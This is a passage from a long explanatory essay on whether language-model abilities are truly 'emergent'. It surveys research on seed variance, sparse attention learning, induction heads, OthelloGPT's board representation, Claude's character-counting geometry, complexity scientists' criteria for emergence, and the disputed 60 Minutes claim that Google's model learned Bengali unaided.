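$$\bar a = q\,a_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{failure}}$$

which rises smoothly if $q$ does. But someone who trains only one copy at each size sees a success or a failure. Say the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. One run at each size will then show a single clean jump from failure to success 57 percent of the time, and the jump can come at any of the four larger sizes. In most of the other cases, some larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

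The results on addition were similar. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain network size, while the average accuracy and the share of copies scoring above 20 percent mostly rose gradually. With the same data and training settings, some seeds gave almost a straight line from small networks to large ones, and others gave a sudden jump.

The scoring could have created the two groups, since an answer counted only if all its digits were right. To check this, Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. They took the loss $\ell_i$ on each token of the correct answer, kept the largest one, and averaged it over all the test problems $X$:

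$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i\, \ell_i(x)$$

They used the largest loss because mistakes are rare, and an ordinary average would hide one wrong digit among 39 correct ones. This measure is severe, but it has no threshold, and the copies still fell into two groups. On a second task, counting from one number to another, the failures were more spread out under this measure, so the two groups were less distinct.

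One change in the addition experiment was sudden. Highly successful copies first appeared when the networks had three layers or, in the other series, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes to be the minimum capacity the task requires. Most copies succeeded only at larger sizes.

The counting task also suggests why scores fall before they rise in some cases Wei mentioned. As the networks got wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered. The successful copies kept improving throughout, but fewer copies succeeded at intermediate widths.

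### The same division in language tasks

For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues simulated reruns of the training of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They replaced the parameters in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

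When questions made up 5 percent of the text, most copies of the model with 500 million parameters scored close to zero. At 10 percent, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around 25 percent or higher. A model three times as large reached that level at 10 percent. At 10 percent, the copies' losses on the test questions also fell into more than one cluster, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single group ($p < 0.001$). Their losses on the training text had a smooth distribution with one peak.

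Guessing would score 25 percent, since each question has four options. The two groups therefore differed mostly in whether a copy had learned to answer with a valid letter, although copies well above 25 percent had also recovered some knowledge. Learning to answer in the required format may also explain some of the sudden jumps in published graphs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting parameters. On MMLU in its usual format, the models averaged 25.9 percent. When the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each option instead of its letter, the average was 37.5 percent. So the models had learned some of the answers but couldn't yet match them to letters. The team also trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer,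 and its score in the usual format jumped after about 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and in a continuous metric based on probabilities. Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the three people who wrote the "mirage" paper, took part in this study.

In Zhao and colleagues' third task, a network had to turn a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training text fit both rules, but the text also included statements to copy, which could push a network toward either rule. When 90 percent of those statements favored the English rule, the three-layer networks' scores on the test questions formed a single cluster around 70 percent. Most six-layer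 networks scored 100 percent, and some scored zero.

The copies that scored zero had learned the crude rule and applied it every time. All the six-layer copies had the same design, objective and training text, and "it just predicts the next token" is equally true of them all. Yet some formed questions from the structure of the sentence and others from the order of its words. A critic who called them all mere word-order statistics would be right about some and wrong about others, and could find out which only by testing them. This evidence comes from neural networks themselves, unlike Turner's comparison with human brains.

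### Where luck fits into the dispute

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model either has a skill of this kind or lacks it, while the chance of learning it changes smoothly with size. This corrects Schaeffer and colleagues, because the gap between success and failure can remain even under a continuous metric. It also corrects the view that models can learn a skill only from the size where the score jumps, since smaller models may be able to learn it too, but less often.

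In a lay summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the researchers write that "the switch isn't really sudden at all", although the paper calls the discontinuities real. The summary is describing the chance of success, which changes gradually, while the paper is describing individual networks, which can be far better at the task than slightly smaller ones. The three-layer networks that got 70 percent of the grammar questions right also show that a model can partly learn a skill.

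None of this shows that chance determined where the jumps occurred in GPT-3 or PaLM. On broad tests, chance seems to matter little in fairly large models. The scores of Madaan and colleagues' ten models had a standard deviation below one percentage point on most benchmarks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among runs with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the training text was in the same order for every run.

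Averages can also hide what happens to individual skills. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia models nine more times each. Only two of the resulting 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size. Yet runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with nearly the same average can therefore get different questions right.

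### What an attention pattern is

The extra Pythia runs let researchers look for what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, concluded that the obstacle to gaining an ability is learning which tokens to attend to.

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. It scores the current token and every token before it, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that turns a model's final scores into probabilities. It then uses these weights to average the information at those positions. The attention pattern is the table of these weights for every token in the text. In an untrained network the pattern is nearly uniform, so at the 500th token each position gets about 0.2 percent of the weight. After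 training, a head may put almost all its weight on one position, such as the token just before the current one. A pattern is sparse if only a few positions get much weight.

Baherwani and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with what they call the linear-map task. The network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the old ones, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1s. Take the input

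1011 0010 0110 1001

and suppose that the first new bit depends on positions 2, 7 and 11. Those positions hold 0, 1 and 1, so the new bit is 0. If the second depends on positions 1, 4 and 16, which all hold 1s, it is 1. The positions stay the same throughout training, but nobody tells the network what they are. For each new bit there are 560 possible sets of three.

Once a network attends to the right positions, the rest of the task is easy, but attending to only some of them barely helps. A network that uses positions 2 and 7 but not 11 is missing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it still has only a 50 percent chance of getting the answer right. Its loss can't fall below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, until it also uses position 11, and then it can fall to zero. This sudden drop is in the loss itself, so it doesn't result from the choice of metric.

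When Baherwani and colleagues trained a network with one layer and eight heads on this task, its overall loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. Each step came from learning one more of the new bits. At one step they examined closely, two heads switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct positions for that bit. Networks with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

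The researchers tested whether attention was the obstacle by adding a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions. With the bonus, networks learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each new bit depended on eight of the old ones, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the bonus finished in fewer than 1,000.

Making the network larger helped only in some ways. Adding attention heads sped up learning, and the researchers suggest this may be because each head searches for patterns independently. Adding layers did not help, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn in 10,000 steps what a single layer could learn. MLP-Mixer, a different design that replaces attention with a fixed table of learned connections between positions, learned the task about ten times as fast as a transformer. So the plateaus come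 partly from the way transformers learn, and anyone arguing that "more is different" has to specify what is being increased.

### Slow progress before the jump

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found, with another simple task, that a model can make progress while its loss is flat. A transformer had to add each number in a list to the one before it, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss hardly fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. Multiplying the attention at those positions by ten from the beginning shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. The plateau remained when a new network started with already trained parameters in parts other than attention, so attention seems to have been the main obstacle here too.

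Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out why the change comes late and then goes fast. In their simplified model, a network reads $T$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers, and only the last token matters. Let $w$ measure how well the network has learned what to do with that token, and let $\Delta a$ be the lead of its attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

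$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt d\,T}, \qquad \frac{d(\Delta a)}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

At first the network learns slowly because the important token gets only $1/T$ of the attention. But as $w$ grows it speeds up $\Delta a$, and as $\Delta a$ grows it speeds up $w$. The solution is

$$\Delta a = \cosh\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt d\,T}\right) - 1$$

With 512 tokens, the important token starts with 0.2 percent of the attention. The formula is only a rough guide beyond the early stage, but if we extend it and measure time in units of $\sqrt d\,T$, the share is 0.3 percent after one unit, 3 percent after two and 94 percent after three. These equations are continuous, but anyone who tested the network at the second unit and again at the third would see a sudden change.

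The equations also imply that longer inputs delay the change. Baherwani and colleagues saw this when they trained transformers on cellular automata. The loss fell smoothly with small grids, but with larger ones it plateaued and then dropped sharply. With 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. Each cell's next state still depended only on that cell and its two neighbors, but the network had to find those three in a longer input. When the researchers added a bonus for the right positions, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of grid size.

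### Bringing an ability forward in Pythia

Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues had to find the important ones in Pythia by experiment. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Pythia's developers saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps for most of its training. The researchers gave these checkpoints a prompt that repeated a string of tokens but left out the last token the second time, and looked for the first checkpoint that ranked the missing token highest.

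Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. They found similar changes on three other prompts, which involved completing a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

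They then took the checkpoint from just before the change and replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time with the pattern from the checkpoint just after, leaving all other parameters unchanged. They identified the 16 heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right token. Replacing all 16 together recovered most of the improvement, so the older checkpoint could already do much of the remaining computation. In the string-copying task, the model needs two of these heads, one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the place to copy from.

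The checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, which is less than one percent of Pythia's training but about 2 billion tokens, so this experiment can't rule out a gradual change within that interval. The transplant brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint. The researchers also chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result. When they tried other strings, the model learned to copy them at different times, using sets of heads that overlapped only partly, though far more than chance would predict. A score averaged over many strings would therefore rise more gradually.

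*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separated a network's loss by individual example and by direction of change in the network's parameters. In a network learning three-digit addition, it found separate breakthroughs for particular digit positions and for carrying. The overall loss can still fall smoothly because it combines many such breakthroughs that happen at different times.

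The timing of an abrupt change isn't always a matter of luck. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. If the model reads $B$ passages of $C$ tokens at each step, these heads begin to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

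steps. Doubling the length of the passages cuts this by about a third. The formula fits models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and a model's size made no significant difference. Here an abrupt change comes from more training, not from a larger model. Individual runs also show signs of what is coming. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, as Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports, a head that looks at the previous token always formed before the network learned to continue repeated sequences.

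### A phase transition in a simplified attention layer

One result comes closer to the kind of phase transition that Anderson described. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a single attention layer that has to find the one token in a sequence that carries a hidden signal. The heads are interchangeable, so the problem has a symmetry. The control variable is the number of training sequences divided by the number of values in each token, and the order parameter is how closely each head's parameters align with each part of the signal. When the number of sequences and the number of values per token both grow toward infinity with their ratio fixed, the test error has a true kink at a critical value of that ratio, where heads begin to specialize in different parts of the signal.

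The calculation also suggests that broken symmetry is not in itself an ability. With little data and only a weak penalty on large parameters, the heads become different from one another by fitting chance patterns in the training examples, before they learn anything useful.

The result depends on an assumption from statistical physics that nobody has proved for this kind of problem, though simulations with 2,000 values per token agree with it. Catteau and colleagues also trained small versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on datasets of different sizes. Heads that track grammatical relations appeared over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes, and the error changed abruptly as they did. The curves resemble those of the simplified layer, but this doesn't prove that BERT has a true phase transition. In both cases the researchers varied the amount of data, so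 the results don't explain jumps that come from adding parameters.

### Real jumps with ordinary causes

All these experiments are far removed from today's leading models. The Pythia models in Baherwani and colleagues' study have at most 410 million parameters, and the researchers say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Zhao and colleagues' 80 copies of Qwen shared nearly all their starting parameters, so they may not vary as much as 80 models trained from scratch would. Both studies use simple tasks. A related line of small experiments examines networks that generalize long after memorizing their training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cautions that nobody has shown that the numerical results of those experiments carry over directly to large-scale training.

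Even so, the experiments show that some abrupt changes are real. Critics can't attribute every jump to how performance is scored, because the loss itself drops abruptly when networks learn the linear-map task. Someone who makes the emergence reply also can't present such jumps as inexplicable, because in the best-studied cases researchers can identify which positions a network had to attend to and can make it learn sooner by directing its attention there.

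Yudkowsky complained that this sort of explanation was missing when people said only that an ability "emerged". It explains the ability without attributing it to the individual parts. A model can continue a repeated string if it has both a head that looks at the previous token and a head that finds the place to copy from, but neither head can do this alone.

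## What complexity scientists require before they call a system emergent

Some complexity scientists, who study systems with many interacting parts, think a system should be called "emergent" only if there is an explanation like the one involving the two attention heads. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, all of the Santa Fe Institute, set out their requirements in *Large Language Models and Emergence*.

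The three researchers require a claim of emergence to identify coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behavior without reference to individual weights. It isn't enough that an ability appeared suddenly or that nobody trained the model for it. Engineers use coarse-grained variables when they predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure and ignore the molecules. The change from molecules to fluid doesn't have to be abrupt.

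Carroll and Parola's definition also requires predictive variables, but only an outside observer needs to be able to use them. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think the strongest evidence of emergence through compression is a system that uses the summary variables itself.

### Five conditions

They write that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more of the same components produces a new internal organization with a simpler description. A large number of molecules forms a fluid, which has a pressure.
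2. Criticality: the system reorganizes rapidly as a control variable changes, and the new organization has its own description. A magnet does this at its critical temperature.
3. Compression: the system builds a compressed internal representation and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently. The proposed example is a network that learned to represent the board in the game Othello.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" that it can combine to encode a great deal of data. Cells in the visual system do this with filters that compare the center of a small patch with its surroundings.
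5. Generalization: what the system acquired for one task helps it with different ones. The brain's maps of physical space also process information that has nothing to do with space.

The list is permissive, since the researchers say that meeting one condition can be enough. But a jump in benchmark scores doesn't meet the second condition by itself, because that condition also requires a new organization. They add that a physicist usually changes a single quantity, such as temperature, while the "scale" of a language model covers billions of interdependent parameters and a huge body of text. They see a better candidate in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which a language model's loss dropped abruptly as the model acquired an internal representation of syntax.

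Physicists have similar expectations. *Reviewing emergent computational abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a post on a condensed matter physics blog, says that a key step in explaining an emergent phenomenon is often to find modules of intermediate size that interact only weakly. It also says it is unremarkable that nobody predicted language models' abilities, since physicists have found most new states of matter by accident.

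### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Anderson's crystals are what Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell call "knowledge-out" systems, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure. Their example is quartz, which produces a voltage when squeezed. Its silicon and oxygen atoms have this property collectively, and it did not arise through design, training or selection.

Language models are "knowledge-in" systems, like brains and economies, which take in large amounts of structured information from a complex environment. A larger crystal has more of the same atoms, but a larger language model has more parameters, each adjusted individually in training, and usually more training text. Its new abilities may therefore come from the extra information that training put into it. The researchers say they would hardly call an ability emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it.

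They consider an extreme case in which language contains a more or less complete description of the world and a model has enough parameters to match every detail of it. Such a model could answer any question without forming a simplified internal picture of anything, so its answers would not be evidence of emergence. A sudden improvement would not be evidence either, since a program can fail completely until somebody adds the last line.

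This weakens the analogy with crystals, but it doesn't rule out emergence in language models, because the three researchers accept that knowledge-in systems can have it. Birds, for example, evolved in a complex environment, yet three rules about keeping apart, matching direction and staying together are enough to explain how a flock avoids obstacles. Emergence in a language model does require different evidence from emergence in a crystal. A physicist who sees rigidity in a crystal knows that nobody put it there atom by atom, but someone who sees a new skill in a language model has to look inside to find out whether the model has learned a compact way of doing the task.

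### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) provides one test case, which uses the game Othello. Two players play on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two black and two white discs in the center. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

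The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as C4, and the researchers did not encode that C4 is next to B4, that there is a board or that discs change color. Training reduced the share of the network's top predictions that were illegal from 93 percent to 0.01 percent.

To check whether the model was repeating memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02 percent.

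Next, the researchers used probes to look for the board in the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from that activity, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, while the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the time on an untrained network, so the probes' accuracy came at least partly from what the network had learned.

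These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums, did badly. Other researchers later found that linear probes also work if they classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such probes were more than 99 percent accurate from the fourth layer on. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is more useful for prediction than whether it is black or white.

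A probe can find information that a network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity mid-calculation until the probe's output showed that one square had changed, then let the network finish. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

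Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell accept that the internal board may be a case of emergence through compression, but say there is only weak evidence that the network's predictions depend on it. The intervention results are hard to reconcile with that second claim. The intervention changed activity in five layers and may have affected more than the board, but the predictions matched the altered board almost exactly, even for positions unlike any in training.

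### A bag of heuristics

Their other reservation is that the internal model may be less compact than it first appeared. It comes from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report in which Lin and colleagues studied how the network works out the board and the legal moves. They found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Roughly, one rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors.

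The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. The researchers counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which helps identify legal moves because nobody can play in a corner early in the game.

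Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network uses only a collection of such rules, but they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. Singh and colleagues, including two members of the same team, later tested the idea on every neuron in one layer. Simple decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead. The other neurons apparently take part in computations that don't follow simple rules.

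The claim about the board is compatible with the "bag of heuristics" finding because the two are mostly about different things. The probes and interventions show that the network represents the board and uses it, while the rules describe how it calculates the board and gets from there to a move. A person could also keep track of a game using a thousand rules of thumb.

A reader's comment beneath the report also questions whether a bag of rules is the opposite of an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves repeats one check for every square. If a computer ran all these checks at once, an engineer looking at the circuits would see many small local tests. Another reader notes that the obvious method needs up to 60 steps in sequence, one for each move, while the network has only eight layers. The network may therefore have needed to use many rules in parallel.

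Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that their internal representations of the game could be matched closely with one another. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier work that the models learn the board. The match shows that the result isn't peculiar to one network, but models that had all learned the same local rules might match just as well. After training on the full set of random games, the models made errors less than 0.1 percent of the time when they had to produce one move and about 3 to 6 percent of the time when they had to produce two in a row.

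A harder test is whether a network can use the board for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labeled games, and looked at how it labeled other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different routes, and should often give different labels to games that reach different positions. Instead, the networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves.

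The set of legal moves is also a coarse-grained variable, but it leaves out much of the board. A network can predict the next move from this set alone, but not the moves after that. The Othello network is therefore good evidence for the third condition but poor evidence for the fifth. Vafa and colleagues found a more extreme example in a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, the predicted forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems.

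### Guth and Ménard's change in the weights

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell are more persuaded by a result about double descent in networks that process images. In double descent, a network's error on new examples falls as the network grows, rises as it begins to fit accidental details of its training examples, and then falls again. Some researchers had proposed this pattern as a case of emergence, but the three reject that argument because simple statistical methods, such as fitting a straight line to data with several variables, can show double descent too.

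But Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard, in work that the three cite as still in preparation, report that something inside the network changes at the peak of the error. Every neuron in a layer has a list of incoming weights, and some weights tend to vary together from neuron to neuron. A standard calculation finds the main patterns in this variation and gives each pattern a strength, called its eigenvalue. Before the change, the eigenvalues fall off exponentially. Afterward they are scale-free, meaning that they follow a power law. If $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the $k$th strongest pattern, the two cases are

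$$\lambda_k \propto e^{-k/k_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

where $k_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $k_0 = 10$, the hundredth pattern is about 20,000 times weaker than the first, so the layer in effect uses only a few dozen. With $\alpha = 1$, the hundredth is only 100 times weaker, and there is no clear point at which the patterns stop mattering.

An earlier paper helps explain why these quantities might count as coarse-grained variables. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared image networks trained on different sets of photographs and found that many of their layers had learned similar patterns, although individual neurons did not correspond. They also cite evidence that a new network generated from these statistics alone can sometimes perform about as well as the original. To that extent, the exact value of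 each weight doesn't matter, just as the position of each molecule doesn't matter in a fluid.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* also gives some theoretical support, deriving a link between power-law eigenvalues and performance on new data, though for much simpler networks.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* calls the change that Guth and Ménard found "an emergent capability" without the reservations it attaches to Othello. This seems uneven, because the paper describes their image result as two changes that happen at the same network size, which doesn't show that one causes the other. In the Othello work, Li and colleagues changed the internal board and the predictions changed to match. The image result does, however, involve a change in size, which "more is different" requires and the Othello result lacks.

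### How Claude counts characters

The three researchers wrote in September 2025 that relatively little was known about whether language models contain novel bases or what form these might take. In October, researchers at Anthropic posted a detailed example, the line-break study that Alexander used against the claim that AI is "just statistics". The archival version is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026).

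The task comes up whenever a text has lines of limited width. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line if the next word is "tin", which fits, but starts a new line if it is "aluminum", which doesn't. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters each token contains and add them up.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along one of the coiled curves that Alexander described. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation among them, although the model could in principle have used a separate dimension for each count. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would put neighboring counts too close together to tell apart, and 150 dimensions, which would use too much of the network's capacity.

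To test whether the model uses the curve, they replaced the model's activity for a count of 42 characters with its average activity for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing the dimensions that contain the curve made the model's line-break predictions much worse but had little effect on its other predictions.

The character count is therefore a coarse-grained variable of the kind the three researchers ask for. Lines with very different words but the same length put the model in roughly the same place on the curve. Together with the line width and the length of the next word, that place predicts what the model will do. The study meets the third and fourth conditions in a commercial language model and includes the causal test the researchers found lacking in Othello.

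This is still only one small skill. The researchers knew which quantity to look for, and they say the approach becomes difficult with concepts that are harder to quantify. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting, so the variable doesn't screen off every detail of the text.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems, often by adapting an idea from one problem to another. In their example, someone who knows the inverse square law for gravity, which falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, can apply the same idea to electric forces and to sound. Even a well-documented emergent capability would not be emergent intelligence in this sense.

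They sum this up as "less is more". A calculator beats any person at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to other problems. A gifted mathematician is often poor at arithmetic but can explain a great deal with a few ideas. They say that language models have capability, which may well come to exceed that of humans in many areas, but that intelligence in their sense remains unproven.

Intelligence of this kind is also easy to pass on. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of brain activity that let them infer which set was in use. People who received a spoken explanation developed the same pattern within minutes.

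In *Emergence is Overrated*, a reply published in March 2026, Kilov objects that most human thinking would fail this standard. The first piece of evidence is a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak. Participants read about a general who could not send his whole army down any one mined road, so he split it into small groups that took different roads and reached the fortress at the same time. They then had to find a way to destroy a stomach tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. In one version, where the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution, and perhaps only one of them did so by noticing the analogy. When the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 percent found a complete or partial solution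 in another.

In a 1991 study, Novick and Holyoak taught students to solve a problem about planting a garden by finding a least common multiple. The students then had to solve problems with the same structure about arranging a marching band or packing cookies. Only 50 to 68 percent succeeded, even when the experimenters told them which numbers corresponded.

Kilov adds that experts are narrow too. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo, and chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed randomly. In Kilov's view, experts usually look flexible because they have seen so many cases before. If this counts as intelligence in people, it should count in machines, and a system made of millions of narrow skills, which Kilov calls an "archipelago of experts", could be a general intelligence.

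These studies show that people often fail to notice an analogy, but the results with a hint partly support Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. After one sentence of instruction, nearly everyone could apply an idea from warfare to medicine, which is the kind of quick transfer those writers admire. The garden problem is better evidence for Kilov, because many students failed it even with help.

Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is a real case of emergent intelligence, but suggests that scientists who make several such discoveries may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about 200 will get 15 or more heads (Kilov writes ten, which understates the point). The example shows that luck could produce a few outstanding careers, but not that it did.

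Much of the disagreement is about which achievements should be called "intelligence". Both sides expect machines without unifying ideas to outperform people at many tasks, so neither position supports the claim that such machines are harmless.

### Judgments to check against newer models

Some of what the three researchers wrote about language models in 2025 rests on tests of models that are now old. They say that several abilities once cited as emergent turned out not to be general or robust, and one of their sources is a 2024 study by Mitchell and Martha Lewis. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes the study's method. The models had to solve a familiar type of puzzle, such as what "ijkl" should become if "abcd" becomes "abce". Lewis and Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with other symbols.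 People did much better than any of the models, whose scores fell considerably with the reordered alphabets. Some of the wrong answers came from a simpler rule, such as always replacing the last letter with the same letter.

The puzzles are a good test of whether a model has grasped the idea of "the next one along", but the scores are from the GPT models of the time. Showing that models from late 2026 have the same limits would require running the puzzles again.

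The comparison with mathematicians also needs another look, now that AI systems have produced computer-checked proofs of problems that had been open for decades. The three researchers wrote that nobody had conclusively shown that language models' abilities don't rely on memorized answers or other shortcuts. A model can't have memorized the proof of an open problem if no proof existed. But a correct proof doesn't show whether the system found it with a few powerful ideas or by trying a vast number of possibilities. The researchers had predicted that language models would be extraordinarily useful for problems that need brute force. Evidence of emergent intelligence, as they define it, would have to come from inside the system, such as a single internal representation that it uses in several branches of mathematics.

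They also wrote that no language model had shown the rapid reorganization that a spoken explanation produces in people. A written instruction can immediately change what a model does, but researchers could test whether it also causes such a reorganization. They could compare a model's internal activity after it reads an explanation of a task with its activity after it sees only examples, much as the experimenters did with people and monkeys.

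## Company claims of unexpected abilities, and how they were checked

Most people hear about a surprising AI ability from a company or the news, rather than from a study of a model's internal activity. On April 16, 2023, for example, the CBS program *60 Minutes* aired a segment on its visit to Google and reported that an AI system had learned a language on its own.

### Who said what on 60 Minutes

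In the CBS News transcript *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, three people made quite different statements. Scott Pelley, the correspondent who narrated the segment, called "emergent properties" the most mysterious issue in AI. As an example, he said that a Google program had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

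James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali the program "can now translate all of Bengali". He added that Google had started a research effort to reach a thousand languages, but did not say whether the training data contained Bengali.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't mention Bengali in the broadcast. He said that people in the field call part of these systems a "black box" because they can't quite tell why a model gave a certain answer. Later he described one view that chatbots only repeat what they have seen online, and another that they show emergent properties such as creativity and planning. He recommended humility and did not choose between the two views.

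Some coverage mixed up these statements. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* credited Pelley's sentence to Pichai. CBS told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, the large language model Google later built into Bard, but many people took it to be Bard itself, the chatbot featured in much of the segment.

Google had made a related claim a year earlier. In a keynote speech, Pichai (2022) showed PaLM answering questions in Bengali after a prompt with two solved examples, and said that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning the same sentence in both languages. He did not claim, as Pelley later did, that PaLM had no training in Bengali. When PaLM correctly named the national song of Bangladesh, Pichai said this was not very surprising, since one would expect Bengali texts to contain the answer.

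### How much Bengali PaLM had read

The day after the broadcast, Margaret Mitchell (2023) posted evidence against Pelley's claim. Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, had once co-led Google's AI ethics team. (Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is not related, also criticized the segment.) As BuzzFeed News reported, Margaret Mitchell pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, which put Bengali at 0.026 percent of the training data. Since the training data came to 780 billion tokens, that is

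$$780 \times 10^{9} \times 0.00026 \approx 203 \text{ million tokens}$$

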